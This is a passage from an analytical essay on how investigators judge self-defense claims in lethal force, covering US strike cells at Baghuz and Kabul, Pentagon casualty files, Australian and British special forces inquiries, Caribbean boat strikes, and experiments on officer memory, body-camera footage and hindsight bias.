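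The police explanation also can't be equally true of every kind of force, since more than a fifth of the Albuquerque backlog cases involving intermediate weapons broke the rules. Reviewers also wrongly find against officers, especially when they know that the person died or that the gun was a toy (a later section covers the experiments on hindsight). Where real breaches are rare, such errors could account for a large share of the findings against officers. If 10 of 1,000 cases were real breaches and reviewers caught all 10, the same 1 percent rate of false alarms would mean that about half of the officers found out of policy had done nothing wrong.

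## What investigations of military strikes and raids find

Military reviewers seem to find breaches even less often than police reviewers do. The New York Times obtained 1,311 of the Pentagon's own assessments of reported civilian deaths from air strikes in Iraq and Syria. None recorded any wrongdoing, according to Azmat Khan's 2021 article, reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. Other investigations show that much can depend on how troops describe their actions. In Syria, an air strike needed fewer checks if the unit called it self-defense. In Afghanistan, soldiers on night raids repeatedly reported that the men they killed had reached for weapons.

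### How self-defense became the normal route

From 2014 to 2019 a secret American unit called Talon Anvil directed a large share of the air strikes against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Syria. It was a strike cell, an operations room whose staff watch drone video, choose targets and direct aircraft. Before a planned offensive strike, analysts studied who used a building and estimated how many civilians would die, and a lawyer reviewed the case. These checks could take days or weeks. If American troops or their allies were in danger, the cell could call the strike self-defense and skip many of them.

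In November 2021 the Times quoted an Air Force officer's estimate that the cell had claimed self-defense for about 80 percent of its strikes in late 2018. A month later the paper reported that from early 2017 the cell had claimed it for nearly every strike, even when the target was miles from any fighting. Neither claim comes from a published log, but even 80 percent would mean that the cell routinely used a procedure meant for emergencies.

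The unit could lawfully attack ISIS fighters under either label. What the label decided was how thoroughly it had to check for civilians first. An exception like this can take over in roughly the following way:

1. The rules provide a slow procedure for ordinary cases and a fast one for emergencies.
2. The people who want to act also decide whether there is an emergency. The "hostile intent" rule can also cover threats to allied forces. During an offensive, some allied unit is nearly always close to people who mean to attack it.
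3. The work speeds up. In Syria, senior commanders let officers nearer the fighting approve strikes so that they could keep pace with the offensive. A team that used the slow procedure risked losing its target.
4. Reviewers look at a strike only if someone reports civilian deaths, so nobody routinely compares the label with the facts.
5. New staff learn the fast procedure as the normal one, and a high share of emergencies stops looking strange.

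The Times's reporting supports the first three steps fairly directly, while the last two are inferences about why nobody reversed the trend. An offensive also creates emergencies when allied fighters advance and the defenders shoot at them. The air strike that follows is truthfully described as defensive. This resembles officer-created danger, although an army at war has a right to advance.

Wes Bryant, a former Air Force sergeant who directed strikes from such cells, disputes the Times's account in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022). He argues that distance from the front proves nothing, because a column of gun trucks can be miles away and still be closing in on friendly troops. An artillery piece can hit them without moving at all. A car on a road would be a lawful target only if intelligence about its occupants showed hostile intent. He also cites a 2018 Pentagon review,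 which found that letting lower-ranking commanders approve strikes "did not directly cause any increase in civilian casualties". (Lawrence Lewis, who worked on that study, had his own analysis cut from it, according to the Times's article.)

Bryant is right about the trucks and the artillery. But his other example is an enemy commander who was responsible for earlier attacks and is coordinating more. Like the 2011 white paper on drone killings, Bryant infers an imminent attack partly from a person's role and record. If coordinating future attacks is enough, most of an enemy's leadership always poses an imminent threat, and the exception covers nearly everything the ordinary procedure was meant to cover.

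Other American forces also invoked self-defense. President Obama's stricter rules for strikes outside declared war zones, including near certainty that no civilians would die, had an exception for it. *War Powers far from a Hot Battlefield* (2019) describes strikes in Somalia in 2015 and 2016 that officials explained as the defense of American and partner troops on the ground. It quotes a 2016 Times report that the military had "routinely invoked" the exception, sometimes when no Americans were directly at risk. Lawfare treats the downing of an Iranian drone over Syria as another example. Talon Anvil's internal culture is therefore unlikely to fully explain its self-defense claims.

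### Baghuz

One of the defensive strikes took place at Baghuz, in eastern Syria, on 18 March 2019, during the last days of the ISIS caliphate. According to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, as many as 200 ISIS fighters began attacking the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led militia allied with the United States, at about 4 a.m. After 10 a.m., militia fighters at one position were close to being overrun and asked for help. The militia said there were no civilians in the area. The only American drone still there had standard-definition video, and its operators could not make out any civilians. An F-15 then bombed the ISIS positions.

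A second drone from the American-led coalition was overhead with high-definition cameras, but the strike cell did not know about it. Hours later, the drone's operator reported seeing possible civilians. The military's first investigation found that at least 4 civilians had died. It could not establish the status of more than 60 other casualties, because several women and at least one child in the video were armed.

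The deaths became public in November 2021, when the Times reported them. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a new review under General Michael Garrett, whose team of 20 examined 124 documents and 29 hours of video. The public summary, US Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), found no violation of the rules of engagement or the law of war. The ground commander had repeatedly received confirmation that no civilians were in the strike areas. Garrett concluded that the commander had relied on inaccurate information through no fault of his own, and that investigators could judge him only by what he knew at the time.

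Garrett faulted the reporting of the strike. Investigators had missed deadlines, and commanders never formally closed the case, so the strike did not appear in the reports to Congress. He found no evidence that anyone had done this to hide the strike. An August 2019 complaint to the Pentagon's inspector general had alleged a cover-up, and Garrett agreed with an earlier decision that the allegation was unsubstantiated. Human Rights Watch (2022) called the review flawed.

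The public summary does not explain how the uncertain deaths were classified. Middle East Eye's *Pentagon rejects claims it hid civilian casualties in 2019 Syria strike* reports that Garrett counted 52 enemy fighters, one of them a child, and 4 civilians among the dead. Six months earlier, Central Command had been unable to classify most of the casualties. Better analysis of the video may account for the change, but readers cannot check this from the summary.

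After the Baghuz strike, the military required strike cells to use high-definition video for similar strikes and to coordinate with any coalition drones in the area. Just Security's critical commentary *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021) argues that these precautions must have been feasible all along. The argument is more convincing for coordination, since asking whether a coalition drone was already overhead would have taken very little time. It is less so for video, because the better American drones had left after using up their weapons, and the militia could have lost its position while waiting for another.

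The claim that an ally was under attack at Baghuz seems sound, but the search for a safer way to respond was the weak point. Reviewers can check flight records to see whether another drone was in the area, so this is one of the few claims about missed alternatives that they can settle without guessing.

### Eight hours in Kabul

On 26 August 2021, as the United States was evacuating Kabul, a bombing at the airport killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. Three days later an American strike cell in Qatar followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for eight hours and destroyed it with a missile. The attack killed the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid group, and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

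Commanders had received more than 60 reports of imminent threats in the previous 36 hours, many mentioning a white Corolla. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of Central Command, described the day's surveillance in a briefing (CENTCOM transcript, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021). The table combines his account with later reporting.

| Time | What the drones showed | How the strike cell interpreted it |
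|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | The car stops at a compound linked to ISIS, and its occupants collect a bag | The computer bag resembled one used in the airport attack |
| 11:19 a.m. | Three men unload bags and jugs at an aid group's office | At about this time, intelligence indicated that an ISIS leader was dropping off supplies |
| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men load the trunk at the same office | The cargo was explosives |
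| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a courtyard three kilometres from the airport, and a man approaches | The man was a co-conspirator |
| 4:53 p.m. | The missile causes a large fireball | The car had contained explosives |

According to Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike*, analysts inferred that there were explosives from the size of a package and how carefully the men handled it. McKenzie later said the fireball most likely came from a propane tank behind the car.

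An invented example shows how several weak clues can produce a confident mistake. Suppose the analysts began with a 10 percent chance that this was the bomber's car, or odds of 1 to 9, then saw five events that they judged twice as likely if the driver was a bomber. Each event doubles the odds, so after five the odds are 32 to 9, or a 78 percent chance. But aid workers also carry bags, visit offices and load cars. If an innocent driver was just as likely to do each of these things, the chance should have stayed at 10 percent. The size of the error depends on how likely the analysts thought an innocent driver was to do them.

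Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. His office's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) concluded that those involved had genuinely believed the car was an imminent threat. It found no violation of law and attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time.

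Said called the strike "an honest mistake", according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. In December 2021 Austin decided not to punish anyone.

Someone who makes an honest mistake believes the threat is real, while someone using a pretext doesn't believe in it and cites it to justify an action chosen for another reason. In Kabul, the evidence strongly suggests that the team's belief was sincere. The intelligence reports and eight hours of surveillance came before anyone needed an excuse, and the team had no apparent reason to kill an aid worker. People can also persuade themselves of a threat they want to find, which falls somewhere between the two. They can honestly swear that they believed in the threat, so asking whether they were sincere won't reveal that they persuaded themselves.

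The distinction between a pretext and an honest mistake matters for prevention as well as blame. Independent evidence and a real prospect of punishment can deter pretexts, but they do little to stop people who are sure they are right. Said recommended procedures to reduce confirmation bias. One way is to assign someone to argue that the car poses no threat and to list the evidence that would show this.

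McKenzie defended the strike by stressing that it was not rushed, since the team had watched the car for eight hours, but he also said the threat had left no time to study the driver's routine. These claims are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if the danger became acute only when the car neared the airport. Even so, eight hours was enough time to find out who worked at the office where the men had loaded the car.

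The first public accounts were wrong too. On the day of the strike, Central Command said it had "no indications" of civilian casualties. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* cites documents released later, which show that six of nine witnesses had learned in the immediate aftermath that civilians might be among the dead. McKenzie points out that his command acknowledged the possibility about six hours after the strike. But senior officials continued to defend the strike for more than two weeks, while reporters interviewed Ahmadi's family and colleagues. People outside the strike cell who knew what Ahmadi had been doing provided the evidence that finally discredited the official account.

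### The Pentagon's own casualty files

The Times used public-records requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military judged 216 of the 1,311 reports credible, meaning that the strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Only one file mentioned a possible violation of the rules of engagement. Reviewers recommended a full investigation in at most 25 of the credible cases (fewer than 12 percent). They interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases.

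Between late 2016 and June 2021, Times reporters visited the sites of 60 cases that the military had judged credible and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. At 35 of the credible sites, they found the exact point of impact and people who had been there. Their findings often matched the basic facts in the military's files but frequently differed on the details. They also found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted. The military had reported killing 85 fighters in a 2016 attack near Tokhar, in northern Syria, but according to the Times, it had killed more than 120 villagers.

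Wrongdoing may have occurred even where these files record none. Reviewers mainly assessed whether civilians had been harmed, and a commander could have recorded any discipline elsewhere. The method also made it hard to find fault. In many cases the command that approved the strike also assessed it, often from the same aerial video. When reviewers saw no bodies in the rubble, they regularly dismissed the report of harm, though the footage was often too short to show whether there were any. Police reviews that rely on the officer's written report have the same weakness.

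Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for Central Command, told the Times that an honest mistake, made on the best available information, is not in itself grounds for discipline. That is a fair statement of the law, but it doesn't address whether better information was available, and the files often describe surveillance that was too brief or too narrow. In more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians entered the target area after the weapon had been fired. The Times argues that a wider camera view or another drone could have prevented many of these deaths.

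Nobody can calculate from these records how often strikes broke the rules. American forces carried out more than 50,000 strikes in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan over about five years, and most never led to an assessment. The Times received fewer than half of the assessments it knew about, and its reporters could visit only places they could reach safely. Bryant objects that critics build a picture of systemic criminality from "a few tragic incidences" and unvetted accusations. His objection is weaker against the casualty files than against the reporting on Talon Anvil, because the files are the military's own and cover hundreds of cases. The files are good evidence that reviewers seldom questioned a strike, but much weaker evidence about how American forces carried out a typical strike.

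### Planted weapons

Soldiers on a ground raid are close enough to see whether a man is armed, and they control what investigators later find beside his body. In November 2020 the inspector general of the Australian Defence Force published a redacted report by Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general who had spent four years investigating special forces in Afghanistan. He found credible information that 25 current or former soldiers had taken part in the unlawful killing of 39 people, as shooters or accessories. None of the killings happened in the heat of battle, and most of the victims were prisoners or otherwise under the soldiers' control.

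Some patrols carried "throwdowns", meaning weapons, grenades or radios that they placed beside a body and photographed to make the dead person look like a fighter. Brereton thought the practice probably began as a way to avoid questions when a soldier shot someone he believed was a lawful target and then found that the person was unarmed. Soldiers later used it to conceal deliberate killings.

Brereton also found that soldiers routinely embellished their reports so that killings appeared to comply with the rules of engagement. A commander at headquarters who checked a report against the photographs would have found that they matched, because the same patrol had produced both.

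He made progress largely because he could compel soldiers to answer questions, on the condition that prosecutors could not use their answers against them. That condition made it harder to convict anyone. "Credible information" is also a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Australian police did not charge a former soldier with murder as a war crime until March 2023.

### Britain's Afghanistan inquiry

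A British public inquiry is examining similar allegations about night raids that the Special Air Service (SAS), an elite army regiment, carried out between mid-2010 and mid-2013. Most of the suspicious reports describe an apparent last resort, in which soldiers took a man they had under control back into a building to help with the search, he suddenly produced a weapon, and they had to shoot him.

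In his opening statement in October 2023, the inquiry's lead barrister, Oliver Glasgow, outlined seven raids. Opinio Juris' *War Crimes, Cover-ups, and Britain's Special Forces* (2023) notes that in four of them soldiers allegedly led a detainee back inside, and the detainee was then said to have pulled a grenade or rifle from behind a curtain or piece of furniture. In four of the raids, people were apparently killed in bedrooms, some of which had bullet holes in the walls only inches above the floor. In five, the number of dead was out of proportion to the number of weapons found. Sabbagh (2023) reports that in a February 2011 raid soldiers killed nine people and recovered three assault rifles.

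Comparing the number of weapons recovered with the number of people killed is a simple check that doesn't depend on what anyone says he believed. If soldiers kill D people and recover W weapons, and D is larger than W, at least D − W of the dead had no weapon of their own among those found. In the February 2011 raid, at least six of the nine dead had no rifle. Such a gap can have innocent explanations. Soldiers may have hit bystanders, a surviving fighter may have carried a rifle away, or an unarmed man may have seemed to reach for something. A gap in one raid proves little, but these explanations become less convincing if it keeps appearing in other raids.

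A large gap is a reason to investigate, but a small one does not clear anybody, since a patrol can close it by planting weapons. Soldiers have a reason to do so if they learn that headquarters is counting rifles.

British officers noticed the pattern at the time. In a 2011 email later disclosed in court, one wrote that it must have been the tenth time in two weeks that a man sent back into a building had reappeared with a rifle. A former senior special forces officer, known as N1466, told the inquiry that in 2011 he had compared the number of deaths with the number of weapons and come to suspect that soldiers were executing detainees. He accused his superiors of suppressing the matter. The Afghanistan Analysts Network (2025) reports that most of the people the troops recorded killing in self-defense had been detainees.

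The seven raids weren't chosen at random, so calculating the odds against so many coincidences would be misleading. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detainee reaches for a hidden weapon in one raid out of 20. The chance of this happening in at least four of seven randomly chosen raids is about 1 in 5,000. But if the troops carried out 200 raids, about 10 would include such an incident on average, and a barrister looking for suspicious cases could easily find four. The email is more persuasive in this respect, because ten such incidents in two weeks can't be explained by picking cases from several years of raids. A proper test would need the number of raids, detainees, deaths and weapons for every unit, including units that nobody has accused.

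After a BBC program reported 54 suspicious killings by one SAS unit over six months, the Ministry of Defence called its conclusions "unjustified". The ministry has accepted that military police should have begun Operation Northmoor, their main investigation, sooner, but maintains that there was too little evidence for prosecutions. Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up* reports that Northmoor examined 675 allegations between 2014 and 2019 without referring anyone for prosecution.

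An outside review by Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable, makes that record less reassuring. According to the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Press release for Alan Pughsley report*, he concluded that Northmoor failed because of weaknesses in its leadership, experience, independence, resources and approach. Investigators were still interviewing Afghan witnesses when it closed. But Pughsley thought a separate investigation into the shooting of four boys and young men in 2012 was sound. Military police had referred the soldier who shot them on suspicion of murder, and prosecutors decided the evidence was insufficient. Pughsley's findings are preliminary, and he will revisit them after hearing from Northmoor's staff.

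By late 2026 the inquiry had published no findings on whether the killings were lawful. Its cost was put at £58 million in September (Overton, 2026, *£58m and counting*). That month the ministry admitted a "regrettable failure" after 97 million more files were found (Overton, 2026, *MoD admits ‘regrettable failure’ after 97 million files found*). Barker expected further delays and costs (2026, *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback*). Public hearings on the military police investigations began in October. An investigator alleged that senior officers kept key evidence from being examined (Overton, 2026, *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry*).

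Most of the SAS personnel the inquiry approached have refused to answer questions, according to Overton's *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings* (2026). They may be protecting themselves from prosecution, as innocent people also do, so their silence is poor evidence of guilt, but it makes the physical record more important. The inquiry's investigators have found about 10,000 photographs from the raids. The Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan's *Inquiry update newsletter March 2026* (2026) describes a forensic program that compares such photographs with the soldiers' written accounts and is designed to limit confirmation bias. In November, the World Socialist Web Site's *Photographs from UK inquiry appear to show Afghans shot in their beds* (2026) reported that the lead barrister had said some images might be evidence of war crimes.

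Photographs can contradict an account more reliably than they can confirm one. A bullet hole a few inches above the floor is hard to reconcile with a claim that the man was standing and raising a rifle when he was shot. But a photograph of a rifle beside a body can't show who put it there.

### Boats in the Caribbean

On 2 September 2025 the US military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people. President Donald Trump said they were smuggling drugs for a Venezuelan gang. By the end of that year the military had announced about 35 such strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, which killed at least 115 people. The strikes continued in 2026.

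The administration first justified the strikes as national self-defense. In October 2025 it told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. If that were correct, the people on the boats could count as enemy fighters, whom the military may attack without first trying to capture them. Many specialists in the law of war reject the argument because smuggling drugs is a crime, not an armed attack. As in Syria, much depends on how the government classifies the situation before anyone looks at an individual target.

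The strikes on suspected drug boats would be very hard to defend under a last-resort condition. The Coast Guard has stopped and searched such boats for decades. The day after the first strike, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the military had, on the president's orders, blown up the boat "instead of interdicting it". In October 2025 two men survived another strike, and the US Navy picked them up and sent them home to Ecuador and Colombia. The administration has argued that ordinary interdiction did not deter the cartels, but that doesn't show that capturing any particular crew was impossible.

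Trump also said that each destroyed boat saved 25,000 American lives. At that rate, 35 boats would have saved 875,000 people, about ten times the number who die of drug overdoses in the United States in a year. The cargo of any one boat is harder to check, because a strike usually sinks it and kills the crew. The government has released short videos but little evidence about who was aboard.

During the first attack, the military struck the boat a second time and killed two survivors clinging to the wreckage. Members of Congress who later watched the video in private disagreed about what it showed. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said the men were trying to right the boat and stay in the fight. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, described shipwrecked men with no means of getting away. The law of war protects the shipwrecked, so the second strike could be unlawful even if the United States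 really was at war with the cartels.

After Baghuz and Kabul, the Pentagon began building a permanent staff to investigate this kind of question. Austin's 2022 plan led to a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and specialists in military commands who were meant to reduce civilian deaths and learn from past cases. In early 2025, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department began to dismantle the center and the related policy office, although Congress had required the center by law. Bryant, who defended strike cells in 2022, went on to lead the center's work on assessing civilian harm and has since publicly condemned the boat strikes as illegal.

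## Experiments on memory, explanation and hindsight

An officer who gives a false account of a shooting may sincerely believe it. In experiments, officers give accounts that leave out blows they struck minutes earlier, and people judge the same video differently depending on what they hear about the outcome. Both problems affect last-resort conditions, because a reviewer has to work out what the actor saw and then judge the decision without being swayed by the outcome.

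### How an honest account can be wrong

People store fragments of an event and rebuild the rest when they recall it, using what they expected to happen and what they have learned since. They also forget where details came from, so a witness who reads about a knife may later remember seeing one. Stress makes all this worse. *MCCA Policy Recommendation* (Smith, 2024), a statement for an association of big-city police chiefs, cites a study of more than 100 officers who had been in shootings, 94 percent of whom reported altered perceptions before or while they fired.

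Mistakes about alternatives are particularly hard to catch. In the invented case from the first section, the officer in the car park might never have noticed the parked van, and so might honestly say that he had no cover. His report would not mention the van, and a reviewer who had only the report would not know to ask about it.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs and picked the more attractive face. Sometimes the experimenters used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants caught only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often explained the choice without hesitation, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Officers have much stronger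 reasons to remember why they fired, so the detection rate may not apply to shootings. Still, people can evidently make up a fluent explanation without meaning to deceive.

### What officers leave out, and what video changes

In *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy* (2015), Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues tested how much officers get wrong when they report an incident minutes later. Eleven officers from the Phoenix area climbed four flights of stairs to a staged domestic argument and fought a training dummy that stood in for one of the actors. Cameras recorded the fight, in most cases from the officers' glasses. The officers then handled a traffic stop and a theft report as distractions, and started writing about the argument 15 to 20 minutes after it ended. After finishing, they watched the video and corrected their reports.

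On average, each officer corrected 2.6 minor errors, 5.4 moderate ones and 0.9 major ones. Putting uses of force in the wrong order counted as a moderate error, and leaving one out counted as a major error. After watching their own recordings, two officers still omitted a total of nine uses of force that were clearly visible on them. None of the eleven officers reported a handgun that had been lying in plain view, yet nine said they felt very confident in the detail of their corrected report.

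TASER International, which made the cameras, funded the study, and several of the study's authors owned the company's stock. Two authors graded the reports. The study had no comparison group that reread its reports without the video, so some of the corrections may have come from rereading alone. This weakens the estimate of how much video helps more than it weakens the finding that the first reports contained serious errors.

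Watching video can also make people drop details they remembered correctly. In *Law and (rec)order*, Adams, Paterson and MacDougall (2020) showed 97 students a theft in a virtual-reality bar. The headset showed 110 degrees of the scene, but a simulated chest camera recorded only 60. A week later, half the students wrote a statement. Half of all the students then watched their own footage while the rest watched an unrelated video. Finally, those who had already written a statement revised it, and the others wrote their first. The footage made statements more complete and accurate, but students who revised an earlier statement also cut true details that their camera had missed. An officer revising a statement might likewise delete a true mention of a second man who had been standing just outside the frame.

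A report by the US Department of Justice on whether officers should review footage describes several larger studies, which mostly found that reviewing it helps. Among 362 police recruits in a simulated use of force, those who reviewed footage made fewer factual errors. In a study of 51 officers, reviewing footage added detail but did not significantly change accuracy. In a Dutch experiment, 102 officers handled a staged call in pairs. One officer in each pair watched the video before writing a report, and the other wrote first. The two groups' reports did not differ significantly in detail or accuracy, and the officers who wrote first improved theirs after watching the video.

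Only one of the studies in the department's review directly tested how footage affects an officer's memory. Kathy Pezdek, a cognitive psychologist at Claremont Graduate University, and two colleagues put 61 officers through two scenarios in a shooting simulator. The officers answered questions immediately and again a short time later, and some watched the video of one scenario in between. Watching generally made their answers more accurate. It also led them to drop more of what they had first recalled, add more new details, and remember their own state of mind differently. Nobody could check whether the later answers about state of mind were better, because a camera cannot record what an officer was thinking.

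Two preregistered experiments published in 2024 compared police officers with civilians, the kind of people who might later judge them. The officers went through an incident live in a simulator, then answered questions about what had happened and the officer's state of mind without having seen any video. The civilians watched the body-camera video online and answered the same questions. The groups answered many of them differently. The second experiment added officers who took part online, which helps to separate the effect of police experience from the effect of going through the incident live. Hearing the dispatch call also seemed to matter, since on one question the officers differed significantly only from civilians who had not heard it.

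The study preregistered only the comparison between groups of civilians, meaning that the researchers committed to that analysis before they saw the data. Every comparison with officers was exploratory, so those results are more tentative than readers might expect from a preregistered study.

Officers in a simulator know they are taking part in a test, and nobody dies. The 2024 experiments did not measure stress, and Dawes and colleagues asked for reports within half an hour. Fear and longer delays would probably cause more honest mistakes than these studies found. Participants also have little incentive to lie, so the studies don't show how many false statements in real cases are honest mistakes.

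### The same video with a different ending

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. In *But did they get it "right"?*, Roche, Fenimore and Taylor (2022) tested a similar effect. They showed 943 young American adults the same short, poorly recorded video of police using deadly force on a Black man, and told each of them one of four outcomes, chosen at random. Participants considered the officers' actions more appropriate when told that the man had been holding a weapon.

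Some of that shift may be reasonable. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of the men in this situation are armed, and that 90 percent of the armed men and 30 percent of the unarmed men would have seemed to be raising a gun. A viewer who can't tell from a blurred video should put the chance that the officer saw such a movement at 60 percent. The viewer should raise it to 90 percent on learning that the man was armed, or lower it to 30 percent on learning that he wasn't. Knowing the outcome is a problem mainly when it changes the verdict of a viewer who already knows what the officer could see. The legal standard is based on the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, so a weapon that nobody could have seen should not count in the officer's favor.

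An officer's account can also influence how people interpret a video. *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017) used real footage from Georgia of an officer beating a drunk man with a baton. In the written report, the officer said that the man had hit him, and the researchers added a claim that the man was carrying a knife. The video showed neither. All 43 people who watched only the video said there was no knife. In the main experiment, 408 people watched the video, and those who also read the report tended to draw conclusions that agreed with it. They viewed the officer more favorably and were more likely to think his use of force was justified. Participants' judgments also depended on whether they had heard that the man was arrested or that the officer was fired and charged. The researchers partly blame confirmation bias, which also affected the team behind the Kabul drone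 strike.

The form of the evidence can also affect how people judge a shooting. Culhane, Boman and Schweitzer (2016), in *Public Perceptions of the Justifiability of Police Shootings*, had people watch a recording of a real shooting, listen to it or read a transcript. In a study conducted before the news coverage of the 2014 shooting in Ferguson, Missouri, people who could see or hear the event were more likely to call it justified than those who read the transcript. Adams and colleagues cite another experiment, in which viewers judged an officer's actions to be less intentional when they watched body-camera footage than when they watched dashboard-camera footage of the same incident. A body camera films what is in front of the officer, so the officer is usually out of the picture.

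Police also worry about what happens when a report and a video disagree. *Body-Worn Camera Versus Officer Reports* (Anderson, Jones and Strange, 2025) describes two experiments on this. In the first, 1,372 people read a report by an officer who had shot a man in the leg because he believed the man had a knife. The researchers told half of them that the video showed a knife and half that it did not, but showed the video to none of them. In the second, 208 people watched the Georgia baton video, in which no knife is visible, and the researchers told them either that it matched the officer's report of a knife or that it did not.

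| Result | Told they matched | Told they did not match |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: average trust in the report and video (1 to 7) | 6.02 | 4.71 |
| First experiment: share who would find the officer guilty | 18% | 46% |
| Second experiment: average trust in the report and video (1 to 7) | 5.13 | 4.62 |
| Second experiment: guilty judgments | No significant difference | No significant difference |

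The 28-point gap in guilty judgments in the first experiment is weaker support for officers' fears than it looks, because participants who heard that the report was wrong also heard that the video showed no knife. Some may have wanted to convict because they thought the man was unarmed, whether or not the report was accurate. In the second experiment, everyone saw the same footage, and the mismatch reduced trust without affecting punishment. However, a baton is less serious than a gun, and a sample of 208 could easily miss a modest effect.

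People did not usually assume that the officer was lying. In the first experiment, 52 percent of those told of a mismatch thought the most likely explanation was that he believed he saw a knife, and 48 percent ranked lying as the least likely. Participants in the second experiment were less charitable, and 40 percent ranked lying as the second most likely explanation.

Online participants are a poor substitute for a jury or a review board. They work alone and quickly, and nobody cross-examines the officer in front of them. Anderson and colleagues did not ask them to apply the legal test for force. They also excluded 22 percent of the people they recruited for the first experiment and 40 percent for the second, mostly because of failed checks or a technical fault. Professionals may do better, but training doesn't make them immune to hindsight bias. In a 2001 study of 167 federal magistrate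 judges, Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich described a case and told each judge one of three results on appeal. The judges tended to say they would have predicted the result they had been told.

### Expecting to explain a decision

Having to justify a decision can improve it, but the effect depends on when people learn that they will have to. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and found that people think most self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they don't know. Since they can't tell the audience what it wants to hear, they look for objections in advance. It also helps if the audience is well informed and asks how they reached the decision, not only how it turned out.

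People tend to move toward their audience's views when they know them, but mostly defend what they did once they have committed themselves. In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, people read the evidence in a murder case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Most gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their judgment avoided this mistake, but those who found out only afterwards did not.

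A police interview after a shooting comes at the worst time by this standard, because the officer has already acted and may face punishment. Officers know in advance that a shooting will lead to a review, but they also learn in training what the reviewers will ask, and an officer with two seconds to decide can't do much self-criticism.

Slower decisions offer a better opportunity for outside scrutiny. The team in Kabul, for instance, had time to let an outsider question its reasoning before the launch. However, most of the accountability experiments involved students and low stakes, and Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability sometimes made judgment worse. For example, people who expect to justify themselves sometimes give weight to irrelevant details to show that they considered everything.

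### Whether officers should watch the video first

Smith argues that officers should be allowed to watch the video before they give a statement. He reasons that memory is unreliable under stress, that the video is often the best evidence of what happened, and that courts have long let witnesses refresh their memories from notes. If officers speak first and get something wrong, he warns, lawyers and journalists may treat an honest mistake as a lie, and a statement on the record "cannot be unsaid". The experiments by Anderson and colleagues support part of this argument, since they found that mismatches between the statement and the video reduce trust.

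The main argument against letting officers watch the video first is that investigators already have the video and need the officer's memory as separate evidence. In *Principles for Developing a Body-Worn Camera Policy for Police Officers*, Pezdek (2023) compares watching first to telling a fingerprint examiner about a DNA match before asking whether the prints match. She expects an honest officer's memory to differ from the video and would be suspicious if it did not. In *Write Before You Watch*, a 2024 law review article, Farber notes that police are trained not to tell one witness what another has said. She also argues that officers who watch first can shape their reports to fit the recording, which can deprive a criminal defendant of evidence that the officer remembered things differently.

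Pezdek's position can also protect officers. Claremont Graduate University's *Using Virtual Reality to Shed Light on the Provocative Subject* gives her example of a suspect who pulls out a phone on a dark street. An officer who says he thought it was a gun is much more credible if he says so before seeing the video than after. An officer who watches first could also invent a justification. The Department of Justice quotes researchers who imagine an officer noticing a gun for the first time in the footage, then claiming he fired because of it.

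Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas about what the statement is for. Deck, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Police recruits' perceptions of the utility of viewing body-worn camera footage*, interviewed 112 recruits who had completed a lethal-force exercise and then watched their video. The recruits strongly supported watching and considered the video better than their own memories. Deck and colleagues conclude that watching probably helps if the aim is a full account of events, but may contaminate the officer's account if the aim is to learn what the officer perceived. The second aim matters more for a last-resort condition. A reviewer can usually count the shots from the video, but only the officer can say whether he noticed the van and thought about stepping behind it.

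Many departments now use a compromise. The officer gives a first account from memory, watches the video, and then adds a supplement that marks anything new or different. Investigators keep both versions. In 2014 the Police Executive Research Forum recommended letting officers watch the video first, but in 2023 it switched to the compromise for serious incidents. Upturn's *The Illusion of Accuracy* calls a similar two-step process "clean reporting". Pezdek advises taking the first account within 24 hours and calls it a myth that officers should sleep first.

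Smith objects that this creates the problem it is meant to solve, because lawyers can obtain a record of the first interview and use every difference to attack the officer. Better instructions to juries and the public might help by teaching them that small differences are normal. Participants in both of Anderson and colleagues' experiments also thought it more reasonable for officers to write first, but in the experiment that tested trust, the order did not affect how much they trusted the report.

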